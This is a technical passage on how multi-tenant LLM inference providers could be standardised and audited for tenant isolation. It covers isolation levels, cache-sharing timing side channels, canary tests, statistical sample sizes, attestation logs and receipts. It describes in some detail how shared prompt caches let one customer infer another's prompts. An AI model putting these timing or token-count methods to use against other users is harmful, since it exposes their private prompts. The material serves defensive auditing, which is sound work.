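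| 3. Dedicated servers | Its own servers and network partition, with firmware checked between customers | A co-tenant who can run programs on the same host | The operator, and shared management and storage |
| 4. Dedicated attested servers | Level 3, plus a TEE that the customer checks before sending prompts | Remote staff, or an intruder who controls the host software | Physical attacks and flaws in the attested software |

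These levels describe what tenants share. A buyer would also need to know the OWASP level, which describes how demanding OWASP's security requirements are. No level covers outsiders who watch encrypted traffic, so operators would have to address packet sizes and timing separately at every level.

A provider that runs a shared engine inside a TEE should call this "level 1 with attestation" so that customers do not mistake it for level 4.

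Even dedicated servers usually depend on some shared machines. NVIDIA's *Workload Isolation* says that bare metal isolates a tenant's servers best, and that tenants must not share the Kubernetes clusters they control. But it allows different tenants' control planes to run in virtual machines on the same physical host. A level 3 certificate should therefore cover the management system as well as the GPU servers.

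Level 4 would also need rules on physical security. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a report by the research organisation RAND on protecting model weights, which strongly recommends confidential computing for its two highest security levels. RAND requires the TEE to protect against physical attacks, but Intel and AMD do not claim that their TEEs stop one kind of physical attack, the interposer attack. The operator would have to make up for this by guarding the buildings and regularly inspecting the hardware.

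### Objections to a standard

Cost is a serious objection to requiring a high level for everyone. At the prices in Together AI's example, a dedicated GPU costs $72 a day. The average user in the year-long traffic study would pay about 33 cents a day for the same tokens on a shared service, so dedicated hardware would cost roughly 220 times as much.

Level 1 would be much cheaper. Separate caches noticeably slow some workloads but still let each tenant reuse its own cached data, and clearing KV cache pages should add little memory traffic. Testing and paperwork might cost a small provider more than the computing. An operator that now saves a lot by sharing cached prompts across tenants would lose more, but those savings depend on exposing customers to a risk they may not know about.

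Technical rules can also go out of date quickly. Researchers demonstrated an early attack on engines that stored one token per block. A standard written at the time might have banned such small blocks, but Addagada notes that vLLM has since removed that setting. The ban would now be redundant for vLLM, and it would never have protected a form whose only unknown field is an account number.

OWASP's versioning is a good partial answer. OWASP freezes each numbered release, so auditors and providers can refer to the same text, and it revises individual requirements in minor releases. A standards body could put lasting principles in the main text and engine-specific rules in an annex that it updates several times a year. Providers would then have to keep up with more frequent changes, and each certificate would have to state the annex version it covers.

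Attackers can measure the cache scope, so the risk of helping them is a weak reason for providers to keep it secret. Sun and Xiao cite a method that uses 250 samples per test to find out whether, and how widely, a service shares its cache. An attacker can also estimate how many tokens an idle engine processes per step by watching how the answers to a burst of requests arrive.

The objection is stronger for software versions and network layouts. A public list of providers that still run a vulnerable version of SGLang would help attackers immediately. Providers should give such details only to auditors and, where necessary, to customers under a confidentiality agreement. They should still announce leaks after fixing them, because customers may have their own legal duties to report.

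Certification costs could also shut out small providers. Large companies can spread the cost of an audit over many more customers, and they have more staff to influence the rules. But exempting small providers would be risky, because a small GPU cloud may host a much larger inference service. In the most serious case SemiAnalysis found, one provider's mistakes put the prompts of people who had no contract with it at risk.

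Shared tools would help small providers more than an exemption would. Most small providers use open-source engines, so the developers of vLLM or SGLang could test each release once and publish the results. A provider would only have to show that it uses a tested version with the required settings, and that its gateway, network and storage follow the rules. OWASP's standard is free to use and adapt, which removes one expense. For level 1, a standard could accept a provider's own published test results instead of an external audit, though customers would have to trust the provider to report failures.

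### Prescriptive rules and outcome-based rules

A standard can use prescriptive rules, which specify what an operator must do, such as adding a salt to the first hash, or outcome-based rules, which specify the required result, such as an attacker's advantage of no more than 0.05. An auditor can check a prescriptive rule quickly, but an operator can follow it and still leak data.

The timing attacks are good evidence for outcome-based rules. Sun and Xiao list four places where the time saved by a cache hit can appear: the reply itself, the requests behind it, other tenants' cached data, and the speed of the hardware after a short rest. They don't claim the list is complete. A rule to delay replies to cached prompts would hide only the first.

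A well-chosen mechanism can still fail in practice. In one of Sun and Xiao's experiments, a GPU released results on a fixed schedule, which should have hidden how long the work took. But the release times varied by about 10 microseconds on average, which gave an observer an advantage of 0.19 to 0.57 at three of the four settings in one test. An auditor who checked only that the schedule was on would have missed the leak.

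A rule to monitor for suspicious traffic would be even less reliable. NVIDIA recommends watching for attempts to try many values, which is a worthwhile extra precaution. But Sun and Xiao point out that an attacker can imitate an honest customer who sends batches of long documents and wants one-word answers. An operator that judges only by traffic patterns cannot block the attacker without blocking such customers at the same rate.

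Outcome-based rules have a different weakness, because a test can only measure attacks the tester knows. Before November 2026, an operator might have timed replies to guessed prompts on a busy server and honestly reported a small advantage for an attacker. Sun and Xiao's newer method would have shown that the advantage was much larger.

Rare faults are even harder to measure. The Cloudflare bug affected so few responses that a test of thousands of ordinary prompts could easily have missed it. A prescriptive rule is better for such faults because an auditor can read the engine's code and confirm that it checks who wrote each page before a request reads it, even if the fault this check guards against has never occurred.

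A standard for inference should therefore set outcomes for timing and slowdown, which testers can measure repeatedly, and prescribe how engines handle memory, errors and tenant labels. It could also let operators meet the timing limit by using a listed method, such as separate caches in every component, without measuring the advantage themselves. This option would help small providers most. The standards body could remove a method from the list if researchers broke it.

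## How compliance with such a standard could be tested

A customer with ordinary API accounts can only send prompts and examine the replies. An auditor inside the provider can also read configurations and cause failures on a test server, but only for a limited time. The provider can check every request as it happens, though customers have to trust the results. A standard would need tests by all three, because each can find faults the others would miss.

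### Testing from a customer's account

The best model for testing from outside is *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025), an audit of 17 providers in September and October 2024. The team wanted to know whether providers reused one customer's cached prompts for another. They used two accounts, a "victim" and an "attacker":

1. The victim sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters, each of which is one token, up to 25 times.
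2. The attacker sends a prompt with the same first 4,750 letters and a different ending, and measures the time to first token.
3. For comparison, the attacker also times a completely new random prompt.

The team collected 250 timings of shared prompts and 250 of new ones, in random order so that a busy spell on the server would affect both sets. The null hypothesis is that the provider does not share cached prompts between the two accounts, in which case both sets of timings should follow the same distribution.

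The team compared them using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two distributions. If 70% of the replies to shared prompts arrive within 400 milliseconds but only 30% of the replies to new prompts do, the gap at that point is 40 percentage points. The team reported caching only if chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 timings in each set, the gap must be at least about 27 points. This strict threshold makes false accusations very unlikely, which matters when an audit names companies.

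Gu and colleagues detected caching at eight of the 17 providers. Seven shared cached prompts between unrelated customers on at least one model: Microsoft's Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. OpenAI did so on a model that converts text into numbers for uses such as search, but not on the chat model the team tested. For chat models, even a test with 25 victim requests per prompt cost less than $9. The team reported its findings to the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations and updating their documentation.

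A negative result from this test is much weaker evidence than a positive one. DeepSeek's replies reported how many tokens came from its cache, yet the team found no significant difference in its response times. The test can also miss a shared cache if the victim sends too few requests. If the victim had sent each prompt only once, the test would have caught only three of the seven providers that shared caches. Deep Infra and Lepton needed five requests, and Azure and OpenAI needed 25, possibly because they spread requests over several servers with separate caches.

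### Later audits

Later audits also used the cached-token counts that many providers include in their replies. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no sharing between accounts that called the providers directly. When the same requests went through OpenRouter, the marketplace described earlier, customers could reuse each other's cached prompts at all three providers because OpenRouter sent everyone's requests under its own credentials. The sharing stopped when each customer supplied their own provider key.

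Neither timing nor token counts alone would have revealed cache sharing between accounts at both Groq and Fireworks. Groq's timings through OpenRouter did not reach the strict threshold, but its token counts showed cache hits between accounts in every case. In a direct test, Groq's cached replies were slower on average than its uncached ones, so a test that looks only for faster replies would miss the caching. Fireworks did not report token counts, so only timing revealed the sharing there.

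The OpenAI result is less clear. Only 4.8% of requests read another account's cache, well below the 50% threshold Fahey had set for a positive result from token counts. But even a few hits are hard to dismiss, because the prompts were random and an accidental match is practically impossible.

*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a four-request test that also shows when the test itself has failed. Alice and Bob are two accounts that the tester controls. The counts below come from tests of gateway software connected to OpenAI, except those in the last column, which show what a failed test would look like.

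| Request | Cached tokens if Alice and Bob share a cache | If their caches are separate | If the test failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice sends a new, long prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob sends the same prompt | 1,408 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice repeats it | 1,408 | 1,408 | 0 |
| Bob sends an unrelated prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Alice's repeated request reads nothing from the cache, the provider may never have cached the prompt, so Bob's zero is not evidence of isolation. This happens often. Sun and colleagues looked at 28 popular models on OpenRouter in summer 2026 and found sharing for 12 and separation for one. Results for another 11 were inconclusive, and four were not tested. An auditor who counted inconclusive results as passes would have reported 12 passes instead of one.

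Each result also applies only to the route the request took. One gateway program kept customers apart on its connection to Grok models but not on its general-purpose connection. On the default route of one commercial service, sharing appeared in only two of nine valid tests. If each test has a 2 in 9 chance of revealing the sharing, a tester needs 12 independent tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

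A provider that wanted to hide sharing could stop reporting token counts, so customers should time the replies as well. The blog post *KV Cache Timing Side-Channel in Multi-Tenant LLMs* (obormot, 2026) gives customers instructions for doing this. A thorough test also times the requests queued behind the probe, because their timing can reveal a cache hit that the provider has hidden in the probe's own reply.

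### How many measurements are enough

Suppose a cache hit saves 20 milliseconds, and response times vary with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds. A tester compares the average time for cached and uncached prompts. The tester accepts a 1% chance of reporting sharing where there is none, and a 1% chance of missing it where it exists. The number of measurements needed for each condition is:

```
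n = 2 × (2.33 + 2.33)² × (50 / 20)² ≈ 271
```

In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean. The value 2.33 appears once for each type of error, and the factor of 2 is there because both averages vary. The tester therefore needs about 542 measurements in all.

This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The measurements are independent, and each probe uses fresh text, since a repeated probe could hit the cache entry that the tester's own earlier probe created.
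- Both conditions have the same standard deviation, and the tester knows it in advance.
- The averages roughly follow a normal distribution, which a few extremely slow replies can upset.
- Every probe in the "cached" condition would hit the cache if the provider shared it.
- The test is one-sided, so it looks only for faster replies.
- The tester chooses the number of measurements beforehand and does not stop early when the result looks good.

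If the cache hit saves only 10 milliseconds, the tester needs four times as many measurements. An audit of many models also needs a stricter threshold, because a 1% false alarm rate would produce, on average, one false accusation per 100 models that do not share caches.

A test can need far more measurements when the service is under load. In the tests by Abu Bakar described earlier, added traffic cut the timing gap from 0.78 standard deviations to 0.21. By the same formula, a tester would need about 72 measurements per condition to detect the larger gap and nearly 1,000 to detect the smaller one. A tester who planned for 72 and then ran the test under load would detect the sharing only about one time in seven. The tester should therefore measure the variation on the live service first, and report the smallest gap the test could reliably detect.

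### Searching for planted data

Testers can use canaries to check whether one customer's text appears in another's replies, which timing tests do not reveal. A canary is a unique, meaningless piece of text that testers plant in one account and search for in another. For example, one account sends thousands of prompts, each with its own random code. A second account sends unrelated prompts, and a program searches its replies, logs and dashboards for the codes. Because each code appears in only one prompt, a match identifies the request that leaked.

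Canaries must contain no real customer data, and testers should own both accounts. Sun and colleagues followed both rules in their active experiments. Testers should also search for fragments of the canaries, because a model that reads another customer's cache may paraphrase the text or quote only part of it.

Canaries can also test adapter isolation and data retention. A tester could train an adapter to add a code to every answer, then check whether that code appears in answers to other tenants. An auditor could check deletion by searching the provider's storage for a planted code after the promised deadline.

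If a test finds no leaks, simple arithmetic gives an upper limit on how common leaks could be. Let p be the chance of a leak in one trial. The chance of seeing no leaks in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p ≈ 3 / n
```

If a tester runs 3,000 trials and finds no leaks, they can be 95% confident that the leak rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, where 3 is the rounded natural logarithm of 20.

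That is a weak guarantee for a large service. In its August post on serving large models, Cloudflare says that at its request volumes "even a one-in-a-billion mistake would show up regularly". Ruling out that rate would take 3 billion trials without a mistake. Even with 100-token prompts, the input alone would cost about $420,000 at Cloudflare's listed price for GLM-5.3.

The limit also applies only to the conditions the tester tried. Cornelißen reports that the Cloudflare fault affected only prompts too long for the cache, so a billion trials with prompts of ordinary length would not have revealed it. A single prompt close to the maximum length, costing about $1.47, probably would have. Testers should therefore spend much of their budget on unusual conditions, such as the longest permitted prompt, rather than on repeating typical ones.

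### Tests inside the provider

An auditor with access to a test server can easily create those unusual conditions by shrinking the cache to 10,000 tokens, which avoids the need for enormous prompts. The auditor then sends prompts of 9,999, 10,000 and 10,001 tokens. Before each test, the auditor uses a second account to fill the cache with canaries, which make any leftover data in the answer recognisable. The engine passes if it rejects the overlong prompt with an error and transfers no data.

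Cancelled requests need a different test, because the late-write fault in SGLang depended on timing. The auditor can start a request full of canaries, cancel it while the prefill machine is still sending data, and immediately give the freed memory to another account's request. Repeating this with many different cancellation times makes the test more likely to expose any such fault. The auditor can also slow the network between the machines to keep late data in transit longer.

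Other failures worth causing on purpose include a prefill machine crash, a lost network message, a missing tenant label and an adapter that fails to load. In each case, the auditor checks that the engine follows the standard's rule for errors. Public bug reports, like the one that described the SGLang fault before the Cloudflare leak, are a good source of further tests.

An auditor can measure timing leakage better than a customer can, because other customers' requests often interrupt a test on a live service. On the GPU that Sun and Xiao used, about 10 other requests per second were enough to spoil a fifth of their readings, no matter how quickly they sent their own. On a test server, the auditor can replay the same traffic many times, changing only whether another tenant has sent the attacker's target text. A program then tries to predict from the replies the attacker receives whether the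 other tenant sent that text.

Suppose the standard limits the attacker's advantage to 0.05. If the program does no better than chance, the auditor needs about 2,200 runs of each version to have a 95% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the program's advantage is below the limit. This result covers only that program, and a stronger one might do better, so the auditor should include the best published attacks and update the set every year.

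The rule on slowdown is easier to test. One account sends a steady stream of requests while another goes from idle to its full quota, and the auditor measures how much the first account's average time to first token rises.

### Configuration audits

SemiAnalysis's ClusterMAX CLI tool automates part of a configuration audit for rented GPUs. A company that runs an inference service on a GPU cloud can use it from its own account. According to Nanos and colleagues, the tool detects whether it is running on a cluster, virtual machine or physical server, or in a container, and then compares the installed software and firmware with a list of minimum safe versions that SemiAnalysis updates daily. It links to the manufacturer's security notice for anything out of date. The audit takes a few minutes.

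The tool can also check for the NVIDIAScape flaw by starting a harmless container that leaves a mark if the privileged helper program runs code from it. This is stronger evidence than a version number because it does not rely on the provider having installed and configured the fix correctly.

Nanos and colleagues describe the tool as a small subset of their full security analysis. It checks only what a customer can see. The monitoring key that exposed every tenant's data, for example, was a design mistake that a list of software versions would not reveal.

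Version checks also miss flaws that nobody has recognised as security problems yet. The SGLang team did not publish its security notice until October 26, so a version check during the Cloudflare leak would have had no notice to compare against. Frequent checks would still be an improvement at many GPU clouds. Nanos and colleagues found that only a handful had an automated system for following security notices, while the others mostly installed updates monthly or less often.

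### Formal verification

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a program follows its specification in every case. The best-known example in this area is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. In 2009, its developers completed a proof that its roughly 9,000 lines of code follow their specification, and they later proved that it can keep programs' data separate. The confidentiality proof does not cover information leaked through timing.

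A complete serving engine is much larger than seL4, changes every few weeks and depends on GPU software that would need its own proofs. Verifying only the part that assigns cache pages is more realistic. In a simplified model with three requests and four pages, a computer can try every possible order of reserving, writing, cancelling and releasing. This could reveal a late write before it happens in practice, if the model includes delayed messages.

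Proofs already exist for some other parts. The check by Küchler and colleagues, described earlier, can prove that a model's calculations keep the requests in a batch separate. Sun and Xiao prove limits on timing leakage for an idealised system, so an operator would still have to show that its own engine meets the proofs' assumptions.

### Continuous checks by the provider

Only the provider can check live requests for rare faults. Cloudflare has built a check that gives each page of the KV cache a tag, which changes whenever the engine reassigns the page. The server records which pages and tags each request should use. Before the decode operations that the check supports, the server compares this record with the pages' current tags and stops the request if they do not match. In Cloudflare's tests, with up to eight simultaneous requests, the check reduced throughput by less than 1%. Cloudflare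 enables it separately for each deployment.

This check defends well against an engine that sends a request to the wrong page, but it would probably not have stopped the GLM-5.3 leak. The decode machine had correctly reserved the pages involved, so their tags would have matched. Catching unwritten pages requires a record of who last wrote to each page, or a check like SGLang's optional checksum.

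Auditors should test the provider's checks by introducing faults on a test server. They can point a request at the wrong page, leave a page unwritten, and change a page after the transfer. The provider can then publish which of these faults its checks catch. It should repeat the tests with every new version of the engine and run canaries on the live service in between.

### Attestation, public logs and receipts

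Outsiders cannot watch these checks run, but signed evidence, called attestation, can help them confirm which software the provider used. If an auditor has tested that software, the customer knows the test results apply to what the provider ran, although undiscovered bugs and later intrusions remain possible.

A public log makes it harder for an operator to run different software for one customer than for everyone else. The operator publishes the measurement of each software version in the log, which anyone can read and nobody can secretly change. The customer's software refuses to connect to a server whose measurement is not in the log. Apple has used such a log for Private Cloud Compute since 2024.

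The log combines its entries in a tree of hashes, in which each hash covers the two below it and the top one covers the whole list. To prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular one, the operator needs to send only about 20 hashes. Anyone who keeps an old copy of the top hash can check that later versions of the log have not removed or altered earlier entries. Outside observers must also compare their copies of the top hash, because a dishonest operator could show different logs to different people. The log can include faulty software, so somebody still has to examine the software itself.

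A receipt is a signed record that a customer can keep. The Internet Engineering Task Force's specification *COSE Receipts* defines a format for signed proofs about a log, such as proof that it contains a certain entry. A receipt for an individual answer would have to include more:

- hashes of the prompt and the answer
- the time, the model and any adapter
- the measurement of the software
- the cache scope, and the number of tokens the engine processed and took from the cache

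The input to each hash should include a random value that only the customer and the server have. Otherwise, someone who obtained a receipt could test every possible eight-digit account number until one produced the same hash.

If the signing key never leaves an attested TEE, such a receipt is good evidence that the listed software produced this answer to this prompt, and the operator cannot easily deny it later. It does not show that nobody else saw the prompt. The leaked GLM-5.3 answers could all have had valid signatures. But the token count might have exposed the problem, because the engine processed only one token of a prompt that contained more than 681,280. A customer's software could check for such a mismatch automatically if the receipt counted the tokens the engine processed rather than those the customer sent.

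The table lists tests for the main requirements proposed earlier. The frequencies are suggestions. A provider should also repeat the relevant test after any major change.

| Requirement | Test | Evidence | Frequency | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt caches | Four-request test, plus timing of probes and the requests behind them | Token counts, timings and the smallest gap the test could find | Monthly, for each model and route | Smaller leaks and untested routes |
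| No access to another request's cache pages | Canaries with overlong prompts, cancelled requests and injected failures | Search results and error logs | Every engine release | Combinations of events that nobody tried |
| Working page checks | Wrong, unwritten and altered pages on a test server | List of the faults that the check caught | Checks run continuously; test them at every release | Faults that the check does not look for |
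| Separate requests within a batch | Analysis of the model's calculations | Proof for that version of the model | Every new model | Bugs in the engine and GPU software |
| Correct adapter | Adapters that add a code to every answer | Search of other tenants' answers | Every engine release | Mix-ups too rare for the number of trials |
| Clean memory and disks for the next customer | Plant canaries, release the machine and search from another account | Search results and reset records | Monthly sample | Machines outside the sample, and altered firmware |
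| Separate networks and safe host software | Network scan and configuration audit from a tenant's account | Reachable devices and software versions | Versions daily; scan monthly | Unknown flaws and systems that tenants cannot see |
| Private logs and metrics | Search for canaries, and queries without a tenant label | Refused queries and search results | Monthly | Copies stored elsewhere, and staff access |
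| Limited slowdown | One tenant uses its full quota while another sends steady traffic | Change in time to first token | Every three months | The effect of many tenants acting together |
| Approved software | Attestation checked against a public log | Signed evidence and log entry | Every new connection | Bugs in approved software, later intrusions and physical attacks |
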